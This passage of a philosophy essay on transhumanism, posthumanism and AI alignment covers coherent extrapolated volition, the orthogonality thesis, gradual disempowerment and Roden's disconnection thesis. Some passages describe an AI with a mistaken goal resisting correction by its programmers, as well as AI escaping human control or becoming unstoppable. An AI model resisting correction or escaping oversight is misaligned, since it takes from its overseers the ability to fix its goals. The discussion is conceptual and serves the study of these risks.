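His Singularitarian Principles still reflected this confidence, as did *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which set out the technologies and resources needed and proposed the institution that became the Singularity Institute. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he says that he made his mistake about morality at sixteen and could not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, around the time the institute began.

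He called the new goal Friendly AI. In one of his examples of failure, an AI learns to make humans smile and covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His first worry was that the programmers would get the goal wrong on their first attempt and that the AI, pursuing that fixed goal, would resist anyone who tried to correct it. All of this is his own later account, and he warns that he does not trust his memory of those years and finds his old writings too painful to reread.

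### Why a smarter successor need not be a better one

The first of the view's two main claims is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A chess program that searches for winning moves could search just as skilfully for losing ones if a programmer reversed the sign of its score. The standard example of great ability combined with a trivial goal is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

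The thesis concerns what is possible, so it does not show that any actual AI will have a bad goal. An AI's likely goals depend on how people build and train it. If they got the goal nearly right, the result might be nearly as good as they hoped.

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by human morals, and by the standards people use to revise them, "will contain almost nothing of worth". Human values have many parts, and he thinks that losing one important part could ruin everything. He imagines a mind that has almost all of them but lacks boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious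 experience, so no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this last case is possible.

Yudkowsky regards the human desire for new experiences for their own sake as a quirk of evolution that most goal-driven minds would not share. Boredom is useful because it leads people to explore, but he argues that a mind can explore efficiently without it. For example, a machine with a thousand turns on a row of slot machines with unknown payouts should spend some turns trying each one and most of the rest on the best it has found. It would explore only as long as doing so was likely to increase its total winnings.

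He does not require successors to look or live like humans. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, but he thinks it will exist only if minds that value variety create it. In his view, people who expect to admire whatever replaces humanity are imagining successors who already share some of their values.

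If both claims are true, a successor's intelligence is no reason to expect it to share human values, and even a successor that shares most of them may not create a good future. Moravec expected a machine civilization to keep many human priorities, but by Yudkowsky's standard such a civilization could still be worthless.

The fragility thesis is harder to defend than the orthogonality thesis. The three examples each describe a single mind that controls everything and pursues its goal to the limit. If power stayed divided among many minds, or if the strongest left the others some room, a gap in one mind's values would do less damage. The examples also best fit a machine whose programmers write out its goals and omit one. Large language models learn from human writing, which describes boredom, friendship and much else that people care about, so their training probably covers every common human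 value. A model could still describe a value accurately without acting on it.

### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can hope that a superintelligence would discover these truths and follow them. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers describes a version of this hope that he associates with Kant: if full rationality includes morality, an intelligence explosion should bring a morality explosion with it.

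A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* supports the idea that reason can judge goals as well as means. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. He has the facts right, yet his preference seems irrational. If so, it may also be irrational to want a universe of paperclips, and a mind that reasons better than people should be more likely to notice this.

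Bostrom answers that his thesis is about intelligence, which he defines more narrowly than rationality. Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, could still plan brilliantly for the other six days. A machine could also invent, predict and deceive with great skill while ignoring every moral reason. To restore the hope that a superintelligence would act morally, a moral realist has to show that it would find the moral truths and that finding them would change its behaviour.

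The second step, from knowing moral truths to acting on them, is the harder one. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but they were almost evenly divided on whether moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. People often know that something is wrong and do it anyway. A machine without sympathy or shame might treat a moral truth as just another fact to use in its plans.

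Even a machine that acted on moral truth might not be good for people, because replacing them might be morally right. Realists have a stronger argument against tying machines to current human values, because some of those values may be mistaken and fixing them in place could block moral progress. Yudkowsky tried to address this problem in 2004.

### What humanity would want

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that the makers of a Friendly AI should not impose their own values on it. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, which he called coherent extrapolated volition.

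Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond, believes it is in box A and asks for that box. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not help him. Extrapolation applies the same reasoning to much larger changes. The AI would predict what people would want if they:

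- knew more, as Fred would if someone opened the boxes;
- thought faster, which also covers thinking better, so that they noticed solutions they now miss;
- were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition;
- had grown up farther together, because people develop their values in company and not alone in a padded cell.

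The AI would predict the results of these changes from models of people's minds, without making the changes to anyone. Yudkowsky saw that a sufficiently detailed model might itself be a conscious person, and left the problem open.

He called a predicted wish "muddled" if it contradicted itself, as when someone would refuse a banana but complain if nobody offered one. "Spread" meant unpredictability, and "distance" meant how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today. Wishes are coherent when many people strongly agree, with little muddle or spread, and nobody strongly disagrees. A clear, strong preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might therefore outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

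He also wanted the AI to need less certainty to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

In a hypothetical case where the predicted wishes conflict, a hundred people consider whether the AI should remove the capacity for grief from every child born from now on. At first, 70 are in favour and 30 against. Fifteen supporters had assumed that the change would leave love untouched, and they switch sides when they learn that it would weaken attachments, so 55 are now in favour and 45 against. Ten opponents had only been following their neighbours and, after more thought, no longer mind either way, so 35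 remain against.

By a count of heads, the proposal still passes. But suppose the supporters' wishes are mild and muddled, with a weight of 0.3 each, while the opponents' are strong and clear, with a weight of 0.8:

in favour: 55 × 0.3 = 16.5
against: 35 × 0.8 = 28

The AI now leaves grief alone. Yudkowsky gives no formula for such weights, which decide the outcome here. Letting each family choose would not necessarily help, because some supporters may think it cruel to let any child suffer grief, while some opponents think it wrong to take grief from any child. Both groups know the same facts, and more time to think may only make them surer.

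Yudkowsky hoped that there would be less conflict of this kind than people expect, because many disagreements rest on factual errors or on impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. If too little agreement remained, the AI was supposed to shut down safely rather than force an answer.

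*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated grid. Education could give the hunter-gatherer the scientist's wish, but a different education would give him different wishes, and it is not obvious which of these wishes were his all along. Yudkowsky accepted that different possible futures of the same person might design different AIs, and he wanted the AI to leave options open wherever its predictions of those futures diverged.

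Yudkowsky proposed counting the volition of everyone now alive, because AI programmers are ordinary people who deserve no extra votes. He tested the rule by asking what advice he would give al-Qaeda if its members were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would want the other to write in its own morality, but both could accept a rule that included everybody.

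Including everybody now alive still excludes animals and future generations, although the AI could admit them later if the extrapolated majority wanted it to. The majority might also be cruel. If only 20 per cent of people cared about fairness, the other 80 per cent might vote to exclude them, or to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He refused to add a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong and thought that programmers who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", who could review the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off.

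Nobody has built anything like the scheme, which Yudkowsky intended only as a starting point for finding out from humanity what should replace it. Within two days of writing the essay, he had doubts about his rules for weighing agreement, because they might make later improvements too difficult.

### Losing influence without an explosion

Yudkowsky's plan assumes that one team will finish a superintelligence and set it going. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that human values could lose their influence even if this never happens and no AI seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, ordinary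 people lose the bargaining power that came with them.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a possible precedent, since a government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Losses of human influence in one area can also deepen losses in another. Firms that profit from automation can pay for campaigns against rules that would slow it, and a state that depends on those firms for revenue will tend to take their side. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to a competitor whose AI decides faster and more cheaply.

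Making every AI obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners themselves are competing. An obedient AI would help a chief executive replace the staff. But AIs that served ordinary people well could warn them of what was happening and help them negotiate rules they could not negotiate alone. People might also live on shares in automated companies, or on a pension like the one Moravec imagined. Both would depend on governments continuing to enforce property rights and pay pensions after the recipients had lost the power to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight. The argument describes a mechanism but doesn't establish how far the process will go.

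### Would benevolent rule leave people free?

Some people in AI regard a different loss of control as success. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule everyone permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative and thought it better than his greatest fear, that everyone would die. Teslo finds that many people in San Francisco consider such a "handover" to a benevolent AI one of the better futures. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

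Teslo objects that people in that world would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilization. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to such a world. She also doubts that people would still be useful to one another, and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

The best reply is that self-determination is itself a human value, so an AI that took it away would not be fully aligned. In 2004, Yudkowsky used the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty, to make this point. He wanted his AI to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. It would give civilization "emergency first aid" and perhaps set a few background rules that anyone could learn, but not arrange people's lives for them. As people grew wiser, their direct votes would replace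 the AI's predictions about what they wanted.

This would give people far more freedom than the arrangement Alexander describes, but the AI would still judge when they were wise enough to vote. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could interfere, even if he never does. By that standard, people who governed themselves only while a superintelligence allowed it would not be free either. A defender of handover can answer that most people already have little say in the world's future, and that if a few humans controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would depend on their goodwill instead. That makes a trustworthy AI better than a human dictator, but these may not be the only choices.

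The reply also leaves Teslo's question about consent unanswered, since predicting that people would agree if they were wiser is different from asking them. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because he thought humans were too unreliable at such predictions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". He held that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but Fred would have no way to check its prediction about him.

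## Critical and speculative posthumanism

Transhumanists, successionists and people who hold the alignment view all assume that the meaning of "human being" is clear enough. But critical posthumanists think the usual picture of a human, as a separate, rational individual who owns a body and stands above animals and tools, was never accurate. Many of them see singularity forecasts as a new version of that picture. David Roden, the philosopher behind speculative posthumanism, takes the forecasts more seriously but doubts that anyone can judge the predicted outcome in advance.

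### Haraway's cyborg and Hayles's nightmare

Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, published "A Cyborg Manifesto" in 1985. A cyborg is part organism and part machine, and Haraway used it to argue that the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical had broken down. She was writing for socialist feminists, some of whom appealed to a natural womanhood, and the cyborg suited her argument because it has no natural state to return to. She thought people were already cyborgs in this sense, so her argument did not depend on superintelligence or implants.

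In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2026) recalls that posthumanist writing was jubilant in the 1980s and 1990s. He thinks theorists failed to notice that businesses also profited from mixing old categories, because doing so opened new markets. He adds that the heads of large technology companies love the idea of the cyborg.

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar with a degree in chemistry, objected to the forecasts more directly. She began her best-known book, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), after reading Moravec's story of the robot surgeon who uploads a patient. She calls the story "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She could not see how an intelligent man could believe that consciousness would stay the same in an entirely different medium. She spent six years investigating how the belief had become so common.

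Part of Hayles's answer is Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden parties and tries to tell the human from the machine. The test hides their bodies from the start, so intelligence becomes a matter of handling symbols. Hayles compares it to a magic trick in which the audience accepts the crucial assumption before the trick begins.

Another part is the theory of information that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured a message by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If there are N equally likely messages, receiving one of them conveys

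log₂ N bits,

so one message out of eight conveys three bits. The figure is the same whether the message travels as ink or as voltage, and whether it announces a death or a lunch menu. This made the theory extremely useful to telephone engineers. The British researcher Donald MacKay wanted a definition that included a message's effect on the person who receives it, but such effects are hard to measure, and Shannon's definition prevailed.

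At the Macy conferences on cybernetics in the 1940s and 1950s, Shannon, von Neumann, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others applied these ideas to living things. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch contributed a model of neurons as information processors. People began to look like one kind of information-processing machine, and Wiener suggested that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being. According to Hayles, he was more interested in showing that a machine could function like a man than in showing that a man was a machine, and he did not mean to demote people.

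Among later cyberneticians, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that no information crosses the boundary of an organism, which responds only in ways that its own organization allows. Their theory gives little support to the hope of extracting a mind as a file. From about 1980, however, some researchers claimed that computer programs that evolve are alive because they have the form of life, a view that again treats the pattern as what matters.

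Engineers made a useful abstraction, and other people then took it for a description of minds. This history does not show that the description is false. Moravec also did not imagine a mind without any physical carrier, since his patient wakes in a new body. The disagreement is over whether a mind can change bodies and remain the same, and the answer depends on how much a particular kind of body shapes thinking.

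Hayles does not want to restore the older picture of the human either. She takes that picture from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who described the individual of liberal theory as the owner of himself, owing nothing to society. Someone who sees the body as property can imagine trading it for a better one, so uploading preserves much of the old picture. One of her examples of this attitude is anorexia, which the scholar Gillian Brown interprets as a fight to control a body that the sufferer treats as a possession.

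The posthuman that Hayles prefers uses information technology without dreaming of unlimited power or bodiless immortality. It accepts that human life is finite and depends on a complicated material world. She models its thinking on the work of the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who was studying a navy ship when its steering failed. The navigators had to work out their position with charts and pocket calculators, and the group settled into a workable method before any one of them understood it. On this account, people today can think in more sophisticated ways than cave dwellers because they have built smarter surroundings, not because they have better brains. She concludes that if thinking has always been spread across people and tools in this way, people have always been posthuman.

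She later softened the contrast between bodies and information. In *My Mother Was a Computer*, she remains committed to embodiment but says that present conditions call for a more nuanced view than a choice between the two.

### Wolfe and Braidotti on the human standard

In *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), the literary theorist Cary Wolfe calls transhumanism "an intensification of humanism". He is referring to the humanist belief that people become fully human by rising above their animal nature and their bodies. Transhumanists keep this ambition and add better tools. The criticism applies to Kurzweil, who defines human beings by their drive to exceed their limits. In his own version of posthumanism, Wolfe calls for greater humility in a world that people share with "nonhuman subjects". *The discipline and the normative deficit*, a chapter on the ethics of posthumanism, quotes this passage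 at length.

Many transhumanists would take Wolfe's description as a compliment, because they see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. It is a criticism only if the humanism they are intensifying is flawed, as the philosopher Rosi Braidotti argues in *The Posthuman* (2013). Her emblem of the humanist standard is Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*, a drawing of a well-proportioned European male. She argues that "human" always set a norm rather than neutrally describing a species, and that people who departed from the norm, including women and colonized peoples, counted as less than fully human. As Herbrechter explains her position, people never treated as fully human may already be posthuman in a political sense, with no technology involved.

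Braidotti's point is a reason to ask whom forecasters mean by "we". Hayles makes a similar complaint about magazines that described becoming posthuman as a universal experience when it affected only a small fraction of the world's population. The complaint applies less to Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligence guided by humanity's wishes, which gives every living person equal weight.

A humanist can reply that this history shows people applying a good standard unfairly. Campaigners against slavery appealed to a common humanity, and their appeal would have made little sense if the idea had served only to exclude. But the standard itself is also a problem. If superior reason entitles humans to rank above other animals, a machine that reasons better would seem entitled to rank above humans. Resisting that conclusion requires valuing something besides reason, as critical posthumanists have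 long urged.

### Do the two movements converge?

In *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism*, Manfredi Negro (2025) argues that transhumanists and posthumanists, by whom he mainly means critical posthumanists, agree on a good deal despite their quarrel. He compares the two movements to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately because both had reason to fly. The shared environment in his analogy is a weakening belief that humans are special. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave people animal ancestors, and Freud argued that people are not in control of their own minds. Transhumanists responded by trying to improve humans, while posthumanists gave up the idea that humans are special.

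Negro then argues that the two positions are compatible. Transhumanists define a posthuman as a being with greatly enhanced capacities, while for critical posthumanists, becoming posthuman means understanding oneself as an embodied being entangled with other animals and technology. An enhanced person could hold that understanding and so count as posthuman on both definitions. Negro also points out that some transhumanists base moral status on sentience and self-awareness rather than membership of the human species, and that they expect superintelligence to weaken human-centred views of the world.

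This is correct as far as the definitions go, and it refutes the claim that the two movements have nothing in common. But a person can satisfy both definitions and still be unable to follow both movements' advice. Hayles wants people to accept that they are finite, and Herbrechter regards mortality as a bond with every other living thing, whereas ending ageing is a central transhumanist goal. Negro acknowledges that several posthumanists oppose the pursuit of enhancement, and an enhanced person who adopted their outlook might well regret the enhancement.

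One of Negro's main pieces of evidence is also mistaken. To show that posthumanists can be untroubled by leaving the body, he names Hayles as the first of several who argued that patterns of information matter more than material form, and that the body is only a prosthesis. He takes this from another scholar's essay. Hayles lists both ideas near the beginning of her book, but as assumptions of the view she is examining, and she wrote the book largely to oppose them. Negro's evidence about transhumanists is stronger. He notes that Sandberg and Bostrom expect uploaded minds to need robotic or virtual bodies.

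The comparison with wings is also doubtful, because convergent evolution produces similar features independently. Negro traces both movements partly to the Enlightenment and lists Bostrom among the influences on one branch of posthumanism, and Hayles wrote in direct response to Moravec. The movements share much of their vocabulary because they inherited some of it from common sources and argued with each other over the rest.

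### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) starts from a weaker claim than Vinge's, that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical change. He calls this speculative posthumanism, and it could be true even if no machine ever improves itself. He avoids the word "enhancement" because posthumans might not be better versions of anyone. They might gain abilities for which people have no concepts and lose some that people prize.

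He explains what "ceasing to be human" means by starting from the system in which humans live, which he calls the Wide Human, rather than from an essence that all humans share. The system includes biological people together with their languages, cities, laws, domesticated animals and machines. Something belongs to the system, as a toothbrush does, as long as it contributes to the system and depends on it to keep functioning. People and the other parts of the system depend on each other. Financial markets would stop without people, and people could not do arithmetic with very large numbers without the numerals and methods that their culture has stored.

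Next comes a broad notion of descent. A "wide descendant" is anything that results from a technical process caused by part of the Wide Human or by another wide descendant. It could be a genetically altered child, an uploaded mind or an AI. Such a descendant is posthuman if and only if

1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

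Roden calls this departure disconnection. A being disconnects when it can function and reproduce outside the human system, much as a domestic animal does when it goes feral. He noted in 2013 that AI did not meet this condition, because people built and maintained it and other human technology powered it. In *Disconnection at the limit* (2018), he describes disconnection as becoming an independent agent, and says that definitions alone cannot settle what an agent is.

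The thesis does not mention intelligence. A superintelligent program that would stop if people cut off its electricity would still belong to the Wide Human, but a machine no more intelligent than a beaver would be posthuman if it could find materials, repair itself and make copies without help. The unsupervised machines in Moravec's space scenario are an almost perfect case of disconnection.

Vinge's singularity is therefore one of several routes to disconnection. If machines improve themselves until they no longer need people, they disconnect. Biologically enhanced geniuses who go on living among everyone else would count as superhuman minds for Vinge, but not as posthumans for Roden. Roden also describes a slower route that requires no runaway growth in intelligence. Some people's descendants might link their brains and share a rich way of thinking that does not use language. In time they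 might lose the ability to form beliefs that a sentence can express. They and unaltered humans could then no longer take part in each other's societies, and the two groups would drift apart much as species do.

### Why nobody can judge posthuman lives yet

The language-free thinkers illustrate one obstacle to judging posthumans. Most ethical theories assume someone who can suffer, make plans or have a life that goes well or badly. Vinge speculated that closely connected minds might have no lasting self. Roden adds that such a being might have experiences but no sense that they belong to a life of its own, so it would be unclear what doing well could mean for it.

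The other obstacle is that nobody knows which kind of posthuman, if any, will appear. Roden expects disconnection to be an example of diachronic emergence, in which the only way to learn the result of a process is to let it run. The work of the nineteenth-century logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege later shaped programming languages, but no forecaster of their time could have predicted its effect on the world. Novelists avoid the difficulty by deciding the answer themselves. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, software agents take over the economy and dismantle inhabited planets, and readers know this is dreadful because Stross depicts it that way.

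Roden allows that humans might eventually understand posthumans. In his view, humans have no fixed essence, so there is no fixed limit to what they could come to understand, and some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways. After observing one disconnection, people could also better predict others of the same type.

Roden's case for unpredictability is weaker when someone designs the successor. If alignment researchers succeed, people will know something morally important about an AI in advance, even if they cannot foresee how it will live. His argument applies fully only to successors whose makers do not control how they turn out.

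### A dilemma for the welfare argument

Roden's thesis creates a dilemma for anyone who, like Bostrom, defends enhancement by arguing that posthuman lives would be good for the people living them. Changes small enough to judge by human standards of welfare probably do not lead to posthumans in Roden's sense. But if the changes are large enough to cause a disconnection, nobody can yet say whether the resulting lives would be good.

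Bostrom can accept the first alternative without giving up much. His vigorous 500-year-old would still depend on human society, so Roden would not consider them posthuman. The welfare argument can support longer lives and better memories even if it does not apply to strange minds in space. The first alternative is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, because the merger he promises as a benefit would change people far more.

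A transhumanist might suggest proceeding gradually, with people judging each step before taking the next. Roden allows that disconnection could happen by degrees. But each step may also change the people judging it. Suppose someone slowly loses the ability to put thoughts into sentences while gaining a new way of thinking. They may report being satisfied at every stage, and by the end they may be unable to understand what earlier people would have considered a loss. Their satisfaction is some evidence that the change was good, but they can no longer make the comparison that would settle whether it was.

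### Caution, experiment or neither?

Roden argues that people have a duty to assess what their technology may produce, including posthumans, but that they can't assess posthumans that don't exist. He calls this the posthuman impasse. He concludes that people have an interest in creating posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves, because only then will assessment be possible.

Roden considers an objection based on the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause widespread harm. In its strictest form, the principle forbids anything with uncertain long-term effects. Roden replies that this would forbid nearly every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up. A more reasonable version would restrict the work only if there were some evidence of danger, but he thinks such evidence will not appear until a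 technology is already close to causing a disconnection. He concludes that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

The trouble is that information helps only people who can still act on it. Imagine a trial that is equally likely to turn out well, with a value of 100, or badly, with a value of −100. If people can stop a bad trial at a cost of 1, the expected value of trying is

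0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5.

If they can't stop it, the expected value is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.

Nobody could supply real numbers for posthuman lives, but the example shows that learning is beneficial only if people can stop. Disconnection makes stopping much harder, because a disconnected being by definition no longer needs anything humans could withhold. People might still destroy a weak one by force, though they might be killing something with moral status. They could hardly expect to overpower the minds in Vinge's scenario.

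Roden's argument better supports a more modest policy. He says that a working prototype could reveal which technologies can cause a disconnection. That is a reason to stop and study prototypes while they still depend on human support, but not to let them become independent.

Ignorance about posthuman lives does not by itself favour either caution or experiment, since the lives might be wonderful, terrible or neither. But people do know what it would mean for present humans to die or lose control of their future, and Roden accepts that some disconnections could cause rapid human extinction. He says that no one may assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse. But that doesn't justify assuming it would be better, so it can't compensate for a loss that people can already recognize.

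### Grounds for resisting replacement

If there is no human essence and people have always been intertwined with machines, it becomes harder to say what would be wrong with machines taking over. *The discipline and the normative deficit* raises a related objection to critics of humanism, including Hayles and Wolfe. These critics condemn the liberal idea of the human being for excluding others, but their objection relies on equality, liberty and respect, which are humanist values. Without such values, they could not explain why it matters that the border between humans and animals is false. The chapter also criticizes them for treating one individualistic form of liberalism as the whole of humanism.

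Many posthumanists hold that technology has made humans what they are since the first tools. Herbrechter concedes that this view is "a bit of an own goal", because a transhumanist can answer that a species which has always been technological has no reason to resist becoming more so. He would rather ask what problem each technology is supposed to solve and what damage it does. The long history of tool use is then no longer a reason to favour any particular machine.

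His main reply is that critical posthumanists oppose placing humans at the centre of everything, not humans themselves. He says he is criticising humanism's exclusiveness and pride, not its moral achievements, so he can keep the values that the objection accuses posthumanists of borrowing. People can object to exterminating whales without thinking whales are the purpose of creation. Likewise, they need no theory of human uniqueness to object to replacing beings who can suffer and who care about their lives.

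Herbrechter also has a political reason for resisting. He thinks that if AI ever escapes human control, the cause will be people and companies who wanted it to, not a drive within the technology. He wants AI to assist people, and he objects to a few unelected company heads deciding everyone's future. This answers Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, because it attributes succession to the people who choose it.

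The reply is strongest against machines that feel nothing, since they would inherit the world without being able to care about it. It is less decisive against the conscious successors that Faggella hopes for. Herbrechter allows that solidarity might extend to technological forms of life, provided that nobody ranks them above the living world. They could then join humans and other animals but not displace them. This would give humans the same protection as every other creature that can experience its own life, and a different argument would be needed to show that humans are owed more.

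## Humanist and religious defences of the human

Many humanists and religious thinkers believe that people deserve more protection than a creature is owed merely because it can experience its own life. Some base this belief on a nature that all humans share, and others on humanity's relation to God. A newer group denies that humans have a fixed nature and wants to protect people's freedom to decide what to become. The reason given determines which changes to human beings are acceptable.

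### Fukuyama's Factor X

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known argument from human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from its genes, not from the environment. He used "typical" in a statistical sense. People vary in height, for example, but most are fairly close to the average and nobody is twenty feet tall.

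Fukuyama wanted to explain why people have equal rights even though they differ in strength, intelligence and character. He argued that if one takes away everything accidental about a person, something remains that deserves a minimum of respect, which he called Factor X. He identified it with the combination of moral choice, reason, language, sociability, emotion and consciousness in a whole human being, rather than with any single trait.

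Francis Fukuyama also feared piecemeal improvement. In a 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy*, he argued that good and bad traits depend on each other, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. Removing a vice might therefore also remove a virtue that nobody knew depended on it. The political danger is greater still, because a society that redesigned its members might lose their basis for recognising one another as equals.

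Interviewed by Mounk in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama still holds the central idea that humans have a core of capacities, and he calls it "a little bit crazy" to deny this. He admits that science has refuted many older claims about human nature, especially conservative ones about what women can do. That record is a reason to distrust confident lists of what is natural. He also admits that it is hard to get from DNA to actual behaviour, but this helps his case, because engineers who can't trace behaviour to genes can't safely redesign it.

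The usual reply is that human nature has changed before. Ten thousand years ago, nearly all adults could not easily digest fresh milk. Peoples who kept cattle later evolved the ability, and nobody thinks this made them less human. The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that evolution gives no reason to expect any important trait to be present in all humans and only in them. Fukuyama can answer that digesting milk has nothing to do with moral choice, and that he relies on a combination of traits that has stayed much the same throughout recorded history.

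Fukuyama's definition of human nature causes him more trouble. If every child were born with genes that doubled human memory, the doubled memory would be typical and genetic, and would therefore belong to human nature. The definition describes the species as it is at a given time, so it gives no grounds for condemning a change that everyone shares. To object, Fukuyama would have to say which typical traits are worth keeping and why. His argument would then rest on the value of those traits rather than on their being natural.

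### Habermas on growing and being made

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose worry about programmed genes Bostrom tried to answer, bases his argument in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) on how people stand towards one another rather than on a list of human traits. He argues that to lead a life of her own, a person must be able to see herself as its author. Parents usually shape their children through words and example, which a teenager can dispute, reinterpret or reject. But if a parent chose a gene to produce a musician, the child can never answer the intention behind that choice. She and her designer are therefore not equals in the way that two people are when both got their genes by chance.

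Habermas accepts genetic changes that prevent severe disease, because parents can presume that the future person would agree to them. He rejects changes that express only the parents' preferences. His argument also gives a reason to be uneasy about Sutton's age of design, although he was writing about children. If intelligent beings design all later ones, each new being will owe its character to someone else's decision.

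Upbringing is less open to argument than he suggests. Nobody chooses a first language, and neglect in early childhood can leave damage that later conversation cannot repair. Genes also influence people without determining what they do, so a child with a gift for music can still refuse to practise. Once parents can choose their child's genes, leaving them to chance is also a choice, and the child might blame them for it.

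The argument has little force against adults who change themselves, since they choose the change. It applies to Kurzweil's merger only if someone else keeps control of the result, which could easily happen. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that the American company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 blind people with devices that were obsolete and hard to repair. Someone whose memory or judgement depended on a company in this way would share control of it with that company.

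### Agar's limit

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar does not object to enhancement as such. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), he defended parents' freedom to choose some of their children's genes. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he still accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people within or close to the range of what humans can now do. He opposes radical enhancement, which would take important abilities far beyond that range. Radical enhancement in this sense is almost exactly what Bostrom calls becoming posthuman.

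Agar bases this limit on what he calls species-relativism, the view that some experiences and ways of life are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. A woman who finishes a marathon after a year of training has achieved something, even if a being with stronger legs would find the distance trivial. If she became such a being, she would lose that achievement, and the new pleasures she gained would be good for a different kind of creature from the one she is now. Radical enhancement therefore threatens much of what people rightly care about now.

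He also has an argument against uploading, which he calls Searle's wager after John Searle, the philosopher who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. It is modelled on Pascal's wager about God. Let p be the probability that an upload is conscious, U the value of life as a successful upload, and B the value of staying biological. If an unconscious upload is worth nothing to the person who dies to create it, uploading is the better bet only if

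p × U > B.

Agar expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will also have made biological lives longer and better, so B will be high. If B is 100 and U is 150, p must be more than two-thirds for uploading to be the better choice. Kurzweil would put U in the millions, so even a tiny p would be enough. They therefore disagree about U at least as much as about machine consciousness. A species-relativist would deny that a mind a million times more powerful has a life a million times better by the standards of the human who is deciding.

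Agar's prediction about very long lives is less convincing. He expects people who have stopped ageing to become fearful, because they could lose a thousand years of life in a car crash. But young drivers have far more years to lose than old ones, and they are known for taking more risks.

A harder problem is that "what humans can now do" changes. Suppose each generation extends the human lifespan by 10 percent, starting from 80 years. No generation makes a radical change by its own standards, but the tenth generation lives to about 207 and the twenty-fifth to nearly 870. Agar could fix the limit permanently at present abilities, but later generations would then be bound by a limit based on the lives of people quite unlike them. His argument works best as advice to people now alive, who would give up a great deal by changing so much at once. It applies much less to changes their descendants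 may reach gradually.

### The Catholic case

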